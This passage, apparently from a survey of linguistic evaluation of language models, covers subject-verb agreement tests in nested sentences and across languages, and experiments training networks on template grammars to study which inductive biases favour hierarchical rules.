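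The number of conditions also doubles with each noun. A sentence of depth 6 has seven nouns, which gives 2⁷ = 128 conditions and seven verbs to test. With 512 sentences per condition, as in the set that Lampinen used, one depth needs 65,536 sentences. A shortcut may fail in only a few arrangements, such as PSP, which was one of the eight conditions for three nouns. If a tester uses only a sample of the conditions, the set may contain too few of these arrangements.

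Deep nesting is also very rare outside tests. Hardt cites a survey of seven European languages by the linguist Fred Karlsson, which found almost no sentences of depth 3 in writing and almost none of depth 2 in speech. Even the pattern of depth 1 with an extra phrase is uncommon. Lampinen searched Chinchilla's training text for this pattern, allowing any nouns and verbs, and found 181 matches, none of them a test sentence. He read 50, and all of them began with a singular noun. Of the 43 that were actually nested, at least seven contained clear grammatical errors.

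This rarity makes a success more impressive, because the model cannot have memorized the sentences. It also means that a failure matters less for ordinary text. The few sentences of this kind in the training data contain errors, so a model's preference for a wrong form may partly reflect what people write.

People also make errors on deeply nested sentences, so their judgements stop being a reliable standard. In a 1999 experiment that Hardt describes, readers found "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack" as acceptable as the complete sentence, although a verb is missing. GPT-4 was at or below chance at spotting such omissions when given no examples or five, but well above chance with ten. By contrast, Mengkai Wang's *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models* reports that native speakers do distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical nested sentences.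 GPT-2 and Gemma 2 gave the two kinds different probabilities, but separated them less sharply than the speakers did. Where people's judgements depart from the grammatical rule at greater depths, a researcher has to decide which of the two a model should match.

Longer sentences also allow more readings. Forty of the 50 sentences that Lampinen read began with "The fact that the". In such sentences, the words after "that" form a complete statement, as in "The fact that the man near the cabinet holds the keys is odd". In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds", the clause has a gap where "the keys" would normally be. The two structures have the same sequence of word classes up to the inner verb, so a model may process a test sentence as the more familiar "fact that" structure. Meaning helps distinguish the structures when the noun is "fact", since a fact cannot hold anything, but not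 in the test sentences, where both nouns are people.

Leaving out "that" makes more readings possible. In Hardt's example, the phrase "the student the driver saw hit" can also mean that the driver saw the student hit someone, which makes the rest of the sentence ungrammatical. Some verbs in the English nested set, such as "watch", "stop" and "block", are also nouns, which may cause the same problem that Hao found with "like". A tester who lengthens a pattern therefore needs to check for new ambiguities, and should test each added phrase in a sentence without nesting before attributing errors to nesting depth.

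## Carrying the test to other languages

Most of the tests described so far are in English. Many other languages have subject-verb agreement, but translating an English template word for word rarely gives a valid test. The researcher has to check which features the verb shares with its subject, whether the mismatched verb form is an error, and whether the language has the sentence pattern.

### Why translation fails

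English is an unusual starting point because only the third-person singular verb has an ending, so the plural looks the same as the bare form. Spanish has a separate ending for each person and number, and Italian marks both the singular ("parla") and the plural ("parlano").

| Language | What the present-tense verb shows | Effect on a singular-plural test |
|---|---|---|
| English | Third-person singular only | The plural form is also the bare form |
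| Italian, Spanish | Person and number | Neither form is the infinitive |
| Hebrew | Number and gender | Verbs must also match the subject's gender |
| Turkish | Plural ending is optional | A singular verb after a plural noun is correct |
| Swedish, Mandarin | Neither person nor number | There are no two forms to compare |

Agreement can also depend on the construction. A French participle agrees with its subject after "être" ("elles sont montées") but not after "avoir" ("elles ont monté"). Arabic verbs do not take the plural when they come before their subject. In many languages articles and adjectives also agree with nouns, sometimes in gender or case.

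Mandarin has almost no inflection, so researchers test other dependencies. In *Controlled Evaluation of Grammatical Knowledge in Mandarin Chinese Language Models*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2021) wrote six kinds of test by hand. One uses classifiers, words that Mandarin requires between a number and a noun. Songs take "shǒu" and albums take "zhāng", so a model should give "song" a higher probability after "shǒu" than after "zhāng". Relative clauses come before the noun in Mandarin, so a whole clause can separate the classifier from its noun, much as a phrase can separate an English subject from its verb. Other tests check whether a model predicts an object after a verb like "interview", or a main clause after an "if" clause. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian benchmark, lists two larger Chinese test sets that also include classifiers.

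Classifiers are a weaker test of sentence structure than verb agreement. A noun's meaning largely determines its classifier, so a model could pass by learning which words go together.

### Singular errors in English, plural errors in Italian

On the nested sentences tested by Lakretz and colleagues, English models made more errors with singular subjects, while the Italian LSTM made more with plural ones. An English LSTM had the same bias as GPT-2, so the type of network does not explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to the models falling back on the unmarked verb form, which is the plural in English and the singular in Italian.

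This explanation was proposed after the results were known and rests on two languages. But it accounts for the reversal, which an explanation based only on the nouns would not. If plural nouns interfered more than singular ones, as they do in experiments with people, the same type of error would be more common in both languages.

Frequency is another possible explanation, and it is hard to separate from marking because the unmarked form is often the more common one. "Is" and "are" help distinguish the two explanations, since neither is a bare form and "is" is more frequent. Early in training, Michaelov and Arnett's models nearly always chose "is" but mostly chose the plural of other verbs. This fits the frequency explanation, whereas a general preference for the English plural would have favored "are". Counting both forms of each Italian test verb in the training text, as Wei and colleagues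 did for English, would help settle the question for Italian. Until then, researchers should report multilingual results separately for singular and plural subjects, because opposite biases can produce the same average.

### Parallel templates in five languages

Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models*, adapted Marvin and Linzen's agreement templates to French, German, Hebrew and Russian. Native or fluent speakers with training in linguistics wrote the grammars. Each word list has attributes, and a "vary" line states which forms the program may swap in to make the wrong sentences. In similar notation, a French example is:

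```
vary: V[3]
S       → le pilote V[3,s]
V[3,s]  → parle
V[3,p]  → parlent
V[1,p]  → parlons
```

The template requires a third-person singular verb, so "le pilote parle" is correct. The first line limits the swaps to third-person forms, so the program produces "le pilote parlent" as the incorrect sentence and leaves out "parlons". The same grammar could test person agreement if that line included forms in other persons.

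Some of the English patterns had no counterpart in the other four languages, which do not allow a speaker to drop "that". The researchers therefore left out relative clauses without "that" and sentences like "The bankers knew the officer smiles". This weakens the test, because in the seven remaining patterns, agreeing with the first noun gives the wrong verb form only when the tested verb is inside an object relative clause, as with "love" in "The farmer that the parents love swims".

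The word lists also differ. The researchers sometimes used two translations of a noun, and they replaced words that were missing from a model's vocabulary. They excluded inanimate nouns because grammatical gender affected the results in early experiments.

They then trained LSTMs separately for each language on about 80 million words of Wikipedia. The table shows average accuracy over five training runs.

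| Pattern | English | French | German | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 91% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 63% | 74% | 89% | 88% | 76% |
| Across a subject relative clause | 60% | 71% | 94% | 91% | 88% |
| Across an object relative clause | 55% | 52% | 81% | 56% | 60% |
| Inside an object relative clause | 89% | 99% | 74% | 100% | 95% |
| All seven patterns | 77% | 83% | 90% | 88% | 85% |

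The results across a subject relative clause may reflect case marking. In "The officers that love the chef are old", the attractor, "chef", is an object. German, Hebrew and Russian can mark objects with an article, a particle or a noun ending, which the network can use to rule out the noun as a subject. English and French do not mark object nouns this way. In an object relative clause, the attractor is itself a subject, so this cue disappears, and accuracy was 60% or less in every language except German. Case marking cannot explain all the results, since accuracy in Hebrew was also high across a prepositional phrase, where nothing marks the attractor.

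Mueller and colleagues expected models to be more accurate in languages with richer word endings. The rank correlation between average accuracy and an index of morphological complexity was 0.4 for the five languages and 1.0 without German. Five languages are too few to establish a trend, and the correlation fell to 0.2 when the researchers capitalized the first word of each sentence.

A single LSTM trained on all five languages scored 3 to 9 points lower on average than separate models for each language, despite having five times as much text. The languages seem to have interfered with each other, though the researchers note that a larger network might have done better.

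They also tested multilingual BERT, which did well on English but scored only 70% in Hebrew and 65% in Russian on the simple pattern. The Hebrew figure comes from just 20 pairs, because most of the verbs were missing from BERT's vocabulary. Outside English, no pairs were usable for verbs inside an object relative clause, so in the other four languages they tested BERT only on patterns that the first-noun rule can solve.

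### Pairs from annotated text

Writing grammars by hand requires an expert in each language. Treebanks are an easier source of test sentences because the Universal Dependencies project annotates sentences from many languages in a single format.

Bacon and Regier (2019), in *Does BERT agree?*, used these treebanks to test BERT in 26 languages on agreement between nouns and their verbs, articles and adjectives. They hid the noun and checked whether BERT gave a higher average probability to nouns with the right features than to other nouns. Each item compared about 1,500 words instead of two. BERT was right on 94.3% of the items and scored above 90% in most languages.

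That figure is weak evidence about sentence structure. Only about a quarter of the items involve a subject and a verb, and other clues to the noun's number often remain when it is hidden. In French, for example, the article before a hidden noun may show whether the noun is plural. The overall figure also depends heavily on Russian, Italian, French and Catalan, which supply about half of the items.

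*MultiBLiMP 1.0* uses the same treebanks but changes the verb, and it first checks that the change creates an error. For each language, it counts how often verbs match their subjects. When the subject comes first, 98.9% of Dutch plural subjects have a plural verb, compared with 16.1% of Turkish ones. The paper drops any condition with a rate significantly below 90%, which excludes Turkish plural subjects. Without this check, a model would lose points for correctly preferring the singular verb that Turkish plural subjects usually take.

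The program replaces the verb with another form of it from a database. It keeps at most 100 sentence pairs per condition, chosen to vary the words, the distance between subject and verb, and the presence of attractors. Only a sample could be checked by hand, and Indo-European languages are overrepresented.

Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion did best of the 42 models, both averaging 90.2%. Llama scored 97.8% on the languages most common on the web and 81.1% on the least common 60% of languages. Much of this gap probably comes from the training text. The Goldfish models, with 125 million parameters, each learn a single language from at most a gigabyte of text. They averaged 93.8% on the 70 languages they cover, compared with 92.6% for Llama, and their scores did not rise in the same way with how common a language was on the web.

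These results also suggest that many of the pairs are easy. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls the benchmark fairly simple because the Goldfish models average 95.8% on European languages. A model can score well on the benchmark and still fail on the difficult combinations that a template can isolate.

### Choosing the next sentence in a pattern

Blackbird Language Matrices, first described in 2022, are modeled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which a person chooses the picture that completes a pattern. An, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *BLM-AgrF*, built a French version for agreement. Merlo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Blackbird Language Matrices*, describe the wider framework, with agreement puzzles in English, French, Italian and Romanian. Each puzzle gives seven sentences, and the solver must choose the eighth from a list:

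| Sentence | Subject | First phrase | Second phrase | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | computer | with the program | – | is |
| 2 | computers | with the program | – | are |
| 3 | computer | with the programs | – | is |
| 4 | computers | with the programs | – | are |
| 5 | computer | with the program | of the experiment | is |
| 6 | computers | with the program | of the experiment | are |
| 7 | computer | with the programs | of the experiment | is |
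| 8 | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The correct answer is "The computers with the programs of the experiment are broken". Some of the wrong answers violate agreement, while others are grammatical but break the pattern, for example by making "experiment" plural.

An and colleagues started with 32 sets of French phrases, based on an earlier study of human agreement errors. They put each set into three clause types and 24 orders, which gave 2,304 puzzles. They then built two sets of 38,400 puzzles each with more varied wording, using replacement words suggested by a language model.

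Speakers translated the French phrases into the other languages, and the result is only approximately parallel. French and Italian articles show number, so a plural noun phrase is marked twice, while English "the" never changes. Romanian noun endings show case as well as number.

In the experiments of Merlo and colleagues, the language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network trained on 2,000 puzzles uses the lists for the first seven sentences to predict the eighth. The method worked acceptably in English, French and Italian, and less well in Romanian. Most of the wrong choices were grammatical sentences with the wrong number on one of the nouns between subject and verb. The researchers conclude that the system had learned the grammar but not the logic of the sequence.

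The conclusion about grammar is doubtful because the verbs alternate between singular and plural, so a solver can reject "The computers with the programs of the experiments is broken" on the grounds that the eighth sentence should have a plural verb, without comparing the verb with its subject. The score also depends on the small added network, so it is not comparable to accuracy on minimal pairs.

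The four methods suit different purposes:

| Method | Languages | Size | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel templates (Mueller and colleagues) | 5 | 5,600 to 16,800 pairs per language across a prepositional phrase | Control over attractors | Few patterns carry over |
| Treebank items (Bacon and Regier) | 26 | 980,889 items | Several kinds of agreement | Clues remain in the sentence |
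| Treebank pairs (*MultiBLiMP 1.0*) | 101 | 128,321 pairs | Widest coverage | Many easy sentences |
| Puzzles (Merlo and colleagues) | 4 | 2,304 basic puzzles in French | Errors show which rule failed | Tests pattern-finding as well |

### Shared agreement circuits

A multilingual model could handle agreement separately in each language or use the same components for several. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 29 languages and six models from five families, focusing on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one text position to another.

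The researchers' prompts are translations of "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", which the model completes with a verb form. They took an attention head's output from a run with one pronoun, such as "he", and inserted it into a run with another, such as "I". If the prediction moved toward the form for "he", they counted the head as relevant to agreement. They mapped the relevant heads for each language and measured how similar the maps for different languages were within each model.

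Among the 24 languages whose verbs changed with the subject, the maps had an average correlation of 0.59, where 1 means identical patterns. These maps were less similar to those of Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, which do not mark the tested contrasts. English fell in between, and in all six models it was more similar to the first group when the verb needed its third-person "-s". This suggests that models use the same components for languages that require the same grammatical operation.

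The prompts contain no attractors, and the pronoun comes right before the verb. The study therefore shows that models use many of the same heads to match a verb to a known subject, but not that they find the subject of a longer sentence in the same way. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022) found that models use different sets of neurons depending on whether other words separate the subject from the verb, and that neurons overlapped across languages in left-to-right models but not in masked ones.

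Gidi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to ordinary sentences. They excluded prompts that the model got wrong. In the languages that mark agreement, they also excluded verbs whose two forms differed in more than the last token. Their main similarity measure ignores the direction of a head's effect, so a head that promotes the right form in one language and suppresses it in another still counts as similar.

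### What a common score can compare

Comparing one model's scores in two languages is much harder than comparing two models on the same sentences in one language. As Bacon and Regier point out, their Basque examples may be more difficult than their Portuguese ones. Parallel templates reduce this problem, but translations still differ in word order, case marking and how a model's vocabulary splits the verbs. Models are also trained on far more text in some languages than in others, so a low score does not show that a language's grammar is hard to learn.

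Changes within each language are more informative than scores compared across languages. In Mueller and colleagues' results, LSTM accuracy on the simple pattern was 91% in Russian and 100% in French, but adding a prepositional phrase lowered it by 15 points in Russian and 26 in French. Some of the difficulty of particular words and verb forms affects both patterns, so the drop measures interference from the extra phrase better than either score alone. It would be even better to keep the pattern and the words fixed and change only the number of the second noun. Templates can easily generate such matched sentences, which are rare in treebanks.

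## Training a network on a template grammar

A template grammar can generate training text as well as test sentences, so a researcher can train different models on the same text, which testers usually cannot do. The researcher starts with an untrained network and shows it only sentences from the grammar, usually training it to predict each next word, as an ordinary language model does. Since the grammar produced every sentence, the researcher knows every cue to agreement that the network could have used.

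### Training sentences that fit two rules

Most of these experiments use an ambiguous training set, in which every sentence fits both the correct, hierarchical rule and a linear heuristic, usually agreement with the most recent noun. They then test the network on sentences where the rule and the heuristic give different verb forms.

| Stage | Sentence beginning | Hierarchical rule | Most recent noun |
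|---|---|---|---|
| Training (SS) | The singer by the dancer | sings | sings |
| Training (PP) | The singers by the dancers | sing | sing |
| Test (SP) | The singer by the dancers | sings | sing |
| Test (PS) | The singers by the dancer | sing | sings |

On the test, a network that learned the hierarchical rule scores 100%, and one that makes the verb agree with the most recent noun scores 0%. A score near 50% means that the network follows neither rule consistently.

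Since the training sentences favor neither rule, something else must decide between them, which could be the type of network, the training procedure, or some regularity in the sentences unrelated to number. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one of several equally good rules. The design comes from a debate about how children learn language. Noam Chomsky argued that children hardly ever hear the sentences that would rule out simple word-order rules for forming questions, yet they all learn the right rule, so they must be born with a bias towards rules based on structure. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

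### Learning from which words go together

Hobbs and McCoy tested whether a network can learn the correct agreement rule from how often particular nouns and verbs occur together. Suppose a learner hears "the dog on the couch barks". The word "barks" occurs with "dog" far more often than with "couch", so the learner can infer that the verb belongs with "dog". After many such sentences, it may notice that the noun linked to the verb always has the same role in the sentence, and apply this pattern to words it has never encountered together. Hobbs and McCoy call this collocational bootstrapping.

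Their grammar has four templates:

```
the NOUN VERB                               the singer sings
the NOUN PREP the NOUN VERB                 the singer by the dancer sings
PREP the NOUN the NOUN VERB                 by the dancer the singer sings
PREP the NOUN the NOUN PREP the NOUN VERB   by the swimmer the singer by the dancer sings
```

The grammar has 40 nouns and 40 verbs, each with a singular and a plural form, and two prepositions, "by" and "near". In the training set, all nouns in a sentence have the same number, so the verb could be agreeing with the subject, the first noun or the most recent noun. Each noun is derived from one of the verbs, as "singer" is from "sings", only to make the sentences easier for people to read. The network received each word as a single symbol, so it could not use the spelling.

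The program picks a verb at random and then a subject for it. For each verb, the nouns have a fixed ranking, with the related noun first. The noun at rank r becomes the subject with probability

f(r) = K / r^α

Here K is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the exponent α sets how predictable the subject is. This is a Zipf distribution, which word frequencies in natural text roughly follow. Only the 30 top-ranked nouns are used, so the other ten never occur in a sentence with that verb. The nouns in the prepositional phrases come from the same 30, with equal probability.

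When α is 0, each of the 30 nouns is the subject 3.3% of the time. At 1.4, the top noun is the subject about 40% of the time and the thirtieth about 0.35%. At 3, the top noun's share is about 83%. Hobbs and McCoy tried values of α from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and also the extreme case in which each verb has only one subject. For each setting they trained ten two-layer transformers with about 1.6 million parameters each. Each run had its own set of 12,000 sentences, and 80% of them were used for training.

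All test sentences follow the longest template, with 1,000 minimal pairs in each of four conditions. A pairing is new if none of the nouns in the sentence appeared with the sentence's verb in training. Hobbs and McCoy report the accuracies mainly as curves.

| Pairing of nouns and verb | Number of the other nouns | Low α | α near 1.4 | High α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | Same as subject | 100% or close | 100% or close | 100% or close |
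| New | Same as subject | High | High, starting to fall | Lower |
| Seen in training | Opposite | Poor | High | Close to 100% |
| New | Opposite | Poor | Nearly perfect | Poor |

When subject-verb pairings are too uniform, the subject predicts the verb no better than the other nouns do, so the network gets no evidence of which noun matters. It learns that singular nouns go with singular verbs, which works only when all the nouns have the same number. When pairings are too fixed, the network can memorize each verb's usual subjects. It then finds the right noun but has little need to treat all singular nouns alike, so it fails on new pairs. Around 1.4, the subject is predictable enough for the network to identify and varied enough to require a general category of number.

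The networks did not necessarily learn about phrases. They could have learned the simple rule that the verb agrees with the noun that has no preposition in front of it, which fits all four templates and every test sentence. This rule works much better than agreeing with the most recent noun, but it would not help with "The farmer that the parents love swims", where neither noun follows a preposition. The best exponent may also depend on the sizes of the vocabulary and training set, which Hobbs and McCoy kept fixed.

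Hobbs and McCoy then looked for the same pattern in speech to children. From 4.7 million utterances to English-speaking children up to the age of eight, they extracted 2.8 million subject-verb pairs and fitted the formula to the 100 most frequent verbs. The best fit was α = 1.43, and it ranged from 1.23 to 1.46 across age groups. They decline to draw strong conclusions from the match because the artificial sentences differ so much from real speech. The parser label they used for subjects also normally covers pronouns. If "you" and "I" are the most common subjects of many verbs, the curve could have the right slope even though the most common subject does little to predict which verb follows. In the artificial grammar, by contrast, every verb has a different most common subject.

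### Which networks choose the hierarchical rule

Before this, researchers mostly looked for the source of the preference in the network's design. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks to turn past-tense sentences into the present, so that "my zebra by the yaks swam" becomes "my zebra by the yaks swims". "Swam" doesn't show number, so the network has to determine the number of the present-tense verb from the nouns. The training sentences were ambiguous in the way described above. The networks were sequence-to-sequence models, in which one part reads the input sentence and another writes the output.

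They trained 100 copies of each design. The designs differed in the type of recurrent unit and in whether the decoder had attention over the input words. One design failed even on sentences like those in training. The table gives the other designs' median accuracy on the main verb when the two rules disagree.

| Network | Information about phrases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight sequential designs | None | 0% to 4% |
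| An LSTM designed to favor nested structure | None | 5% |
| Sequential network | Brackets around phrases in the text | 0% |
| Tree-shaped network | Uniform trees that ignore the actual phrases | 7% |
| Tree-shaped network | Correct trees | 94% |

When the training sentences did not distinguish the linear rule from the hierarchical one, only the network that combined words in the order given by the correct tree generalized by the hierarchical rule. A sequential network could learn either rule, scoring 91% with each when the training sentences distinguished them, but it generalized by the linear rule when they did not.

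McCoy and colleagues also trained the networks to turn statements into questions. On this task, some sequential designs did favor the hierarchical rule, and the best had a median score of 78%. Copies of another design scored from 17% to 90%, though they differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training examples. Because none of the sequential designs favored the hierarchical rule on both tasks, the researchers concluded that human-like learning may need an architecture with syntactic structure built in.

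Later experiments do not support that conclusion for transformers. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trained transformers as language models on the same data. Accuracy on ordinary validation sentences soon stopped rising, and earlier studies had ended training at that point. Accuracy on sentences where the rules give different answers kept improving for much longer, from under 50% to about 80% on the tense task. Networks of medium depth did best, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely succeeded.

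The training objective also matters. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) compared five objectives on five tasks. One task was a plain agreement test in which the network saw 50,000 present-tense sentences and then chose a verb after "my zebra by the yaks". Only language modeling gave good results on all the tasks, and its average on the tense and English question tasks was still about 75%, because only some of the five runs reached 100%. A recurrent network trained as a language model also learned the hierarchical rule for questions, unlike the same type of network trained only to produce the answer. They report this comparison only for questions, so it doesn't directly overturn the earlier tense result for recurrent networks.

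They propose that a language model has to account for every word of a sentence, and that a grammar with phrases does this more economically than a separate word-order rule for each dependency. To check this, they wrote grammars of both kinds for the agreement data and compared them with Bayes' rule:

P(grammar | data) ∝ P(data | grammar) × P(grammar)

The first factor on the right measures how well the grammar fits the data, and the second is larger for simpler grammars. Transformers tended to learn the hierarchical rule when the grammar with phrases had the higher product, and failed to learn it in a case where the other grammar's product was higher. This is a correlation across a few datasets, but it may explain why the networks prefer the hierarchical rule even though nobody built that preference into them.

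A network can also contain both rules at once. Ahuja and colleagues took a network partly trained to form questions, which scored 30%. Switching off one set of its attention heads raised the score to 100%, and switching off a different set lowered it to 0%. They could find the 0% version, which follows the linear rule, through most of training. They never found it when they added 10,000 sentences that fit only the hierarchical rule to the 100,000 ambiguous ones.

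### Which sentences produce the preference

The mix of training sentences can determine the outcome even when the network and the objective stay the same. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, returned to the tense task and trained transformers from 50 random starting points per setting. All the training sentences were ambiguous. Some had a prepositional phrase between subject and verb ("The keys to the cabinets are here"), and the rest had a relative clause there ("The keys that unlock the cabinets are here"). The researchers varied the share of sentences with relative clauses from 5% to 95% and kept the total number of sentences the same.

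At 5%, most networks scored below chance on new sentences with a prepositional phrase and at about chance on those with a relative clause. As the share rose to 50%, most began to succeed on both. Qin and colleagues explain that a relative clause forces a network to keep track of two subject-verb pairs. Clauses vary in length, so using short word sequences to track the pairs becomes inefficient.

Clauses like "that unlock the cabinets", in which the main subject is also the subject of the inner verb, had a stronger effect than clauses like "that the bears use". The first type allows a shortcut, since "unlock" already shows the number needed for "are". But networks trained on the first type also improved on sentences with only a prepositional phrase, which contain no earlier verb to copy from.

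Different runs on the same data often ended differently. In the question task, every run with stable accuracy on the test sentences finished at either 100% or 0%, while other runs swung back and forth throughout training. All runs had perfect accuracy on sentences like those in training, so that measure could not be used to tell them apart. The average over a handful of runs can therefore match none of the trained networks, and three to five runs, as in several of these studies, are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

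Qin and colleagues also changed the number of distinct sentence structures in the training set. With fewer than 5, the networks memorized the structures they had seen and could not extend the rule to very different ones. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule. By this measure, Hobbs and McCoy's four templates are a very uniform training set. Their networks could still pass because the test used a template from training with new combinations of words and grammatical numbers. Neither experiment shows how the networks would have handled a fifth pattern.

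### Deeper nesting than in training

A recursive grammar can test whether a network extends agreement to structures deeper than any it has encountered. For this purpose, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, wrote a grammar with two settings. In simplified form, its rules are:

```
Sentence → NP[x] VP[x]              probability 1 − p1
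Sentence → NP[x] Sentence VP[x]     probability p1
NP[x]    → Noun[x]  or  Filler NP[x]
VP[x]    → Verb[x]  or  Filler VP[x]
```

The second rule places a whole sentence between a subject and its verb. The filler words have no grammatical number, and a second probability, p2, controls how often they occur. A researcher can therefore change the distance between subject and verb without changing the depth of nesting. Three values for each probability gave nine training sets of a million words each.

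A sentence from this grammar has n nested subject-verb pairs with probability p1ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − p1). At p1 = 0.5, the highest value, about 97% of sentences have five pairs or fewer. Lakretz and colleagues removed the longest and deepest 5% of sentences, so their networks were trained on at most five pairs. They tested the networks on up to ten pairs, with up to 32 filler words between one noun or verb and the next.

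All six types of recurrent network handled longer gaps than those in training. On single subject-verb pairs, one LSTM trained with at most 16 fillers handled 32 in the test. None of the six handled deeper nesting reliably, not even networks with a built-in stack, whose last-in, first-out memory suits nested structures. Most errors were on the middle verbs. The networks usually got the innermost verbs right because their subjects were recent, and some also usually got the outermost verb right, which agrees with the first noun. Lakretz and colleagues compare this to people, who often overlook a missing verb in a doubly nested sentence, but only when it is the middle one.

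Transformers had similar trouble in a more abstract experiment in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation on the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Someya, Yoshida and Oseki, 2024). The strings consist only of nouns followed by matching verbs in reverse order, with three classes of noun instead of singular and plural. Someya and colleagues made ungrammatical versions by swapping two of the nouns or two of the verbs. They also varied the number of words in each class, and reported the run with the best validation perplexity out of 30.

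| Words per class | LSTM, training lengths | Transformer, training lengths | Transformer, longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.6% | 84.0% | 57.4% |
| 50 | 50.6% | 76.8% | 52.7% |
| 100 | 51.0% | 51.5% | 50.7% |
| 500 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 50.8% |

The transformer's accuracy fell to chance when the vocabulary grew, although the rule stayed the same and each network had 90,000 training strings. With more words per class, each word occurs less often, so the network has less evidence for its class. The strings are also nested far more deeply than natural text, which rarely has more than two or three nested pairs. A string of 30 words has 15, and the longer test strings have up to 50. These failures are stronger evidence that the networks lack an unlimited rule than that they cannot handle agreement in sentences people write.

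### Agreement in sentences unlike any language

A network that learns agreement easily might be well suited to human language, or it might learn almost any regular pattern. In *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, Mitchell and Bowers (2020) tested this by retraining the LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues on deliberately unnatural English. They altered about 90 million words of Wikipedia rather than using templates, inserting a special marker at a random point in each sentence and changing what followed.

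In one version, they reversed everything after the marker, so the end of "The man whose dog barks likes apples" became "apples likes barks". In another, they repeated a random word 23 times before the sentence continued. In a third, they used a fixed, random code to replace each word after the marker with another. For the test, they placed the marker just before the verb, so it always separated the subject from its verb. In the repetition test, the repeated word was the wrong form of the verb. After "The dog" and 23 copies of "bark", the network had to switch to "barks".

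| Training and test text | Agreement accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 79.3% | 2.5 |
| Reversed after the marker | 79.3% | 1.6 |
| Repeated word | 73.2% | 4.6 |
| Coded vocabulary | 75.6% | 1.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but with so few training runs the tests could have missed a real drop of several points. In earlier experiments, people either failed to learn rules based on counting words or responded more slowly when using them. Mitchell and Bowers conclude that the network lacks a bias towards the structures of human languages. Their analysis of its weights also suggests that it could distinguish singular from plural in individual sentences but had no single concept of agreement that applied to all of them.

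The unnatural text contained plenty of evidence for its own patterns, so the experiment measures what the network can learn, not which rule it would pick from ambiguous data. But it weakens the common argument that success at agreement in English shows a network is built for hierarchical structure, which does not hold if the network does about as well on text that no human language resembles.

### Carrying the preference to a second language

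If training on one language gives a network a general preference for structure, that preference should help it learn another language whose text doesn't determine the rule. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, using Wikipedia text sorted with a parser. Their ambiguous text leaves out sentences that have a noun phrase between the subject and its verb or clauses nested beyond a set depth. In the other version, such sentences make up half of the text.

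They trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 on 50 million tokens of a first language, then on 50 million tokens of ambiguous English. In the second stage they froze the transformer layers so that the network had to reuse what it had learned. They trained a control group on ambiguous text in both stages. The table shows accuracy on the English part of Mueller and colleagues' template test, averaged over three runs, and the gain over the control under three levels of shared vocabulary.

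| First language | Control | With evidence in first language | Gain, full sharing | Gain, 1,000 shared tokens | Gain, nothing shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.04% | 61.49% | +5.45 | +5.76 | +0.79 |
| German | 52.83% | 54.52% | +1.68 | +2.69 | +0.77 |
| Russian | 51.07% | 52.11% | +1.04 | +1.64 | +0.14 |
| Japanese | 51.24% | 51.77% | +0.53 | +0.13 | −0.26 |

English followed by English is a reference case, since it involves no transfer between languages. Among the other three languages, the gain is largest for German, whose sentences with attractors are most like those of English, and smallest for Japanese, which has very few such sentences. The statistical analysis supports a gain for English and German when the vocabularies overlap, but not for Japanese.

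For the last column, Yamaguchi and colleagues gave every token in the second stage a new identity, so even "the" became a different symbol from the one in the first stage. The gain almost vanished and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sharing only 1,000 tokens between the stages restored it. The networks seem to have needed familiar words to apply the rule to new text. Because the layers were frozen, it is unclear whether a network that could adjust fully would need them too.

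The evidence for transfer between languages is weak. Using German as the first language raised accuracy to only 54.5% on the template test, and it lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, which uses naturally occurring sentences. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* has far fewer English items, so its results are less stable. The template scores combine congruent and incongruent sentences, so they cannot show whether a network was guessing or matching the verb to the most recent noun when a phrase or clause separated subject and verb. Separate results for each condition would show whether training on the first language made the network rely less on the most recent noun.

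### From artificial grammars to ordinary text

If a network learns the right rule from an artificial grammar, then that kind of learner can learn the rule from those cues. This counts against the claim that no general-purpose learner could find the rule without built-in syntax. Failure is weaker evidence, because a different training procedure may succeed. McCoy and colleagues tested thousands of networks and concluded that a preference for the hierarchical rule may require tree structure, but within four years transformers without tree structure had learned the rule from the same data.

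Success on an artificial grammar does not show how a model trained on ordinary text learned agreement. Ordinary text contains sentences with attractors, which are direct evidence against the most-recent-noun heuristic, and a little of this evidence can be enough. In one of McCoy and colleagues' experiments, a sequential network scored 99% on the tense task when it was also trained on the question task with matching verb forms. The question data included sentences like "my zebras by the yak do read", in which the verb agrees with the subject and not with the most recent noun. A model trained on billions of words may have learned agreement from such sentences, from word pairings, from relative clauses, or from some combination, and testing the finished model cannot show which.

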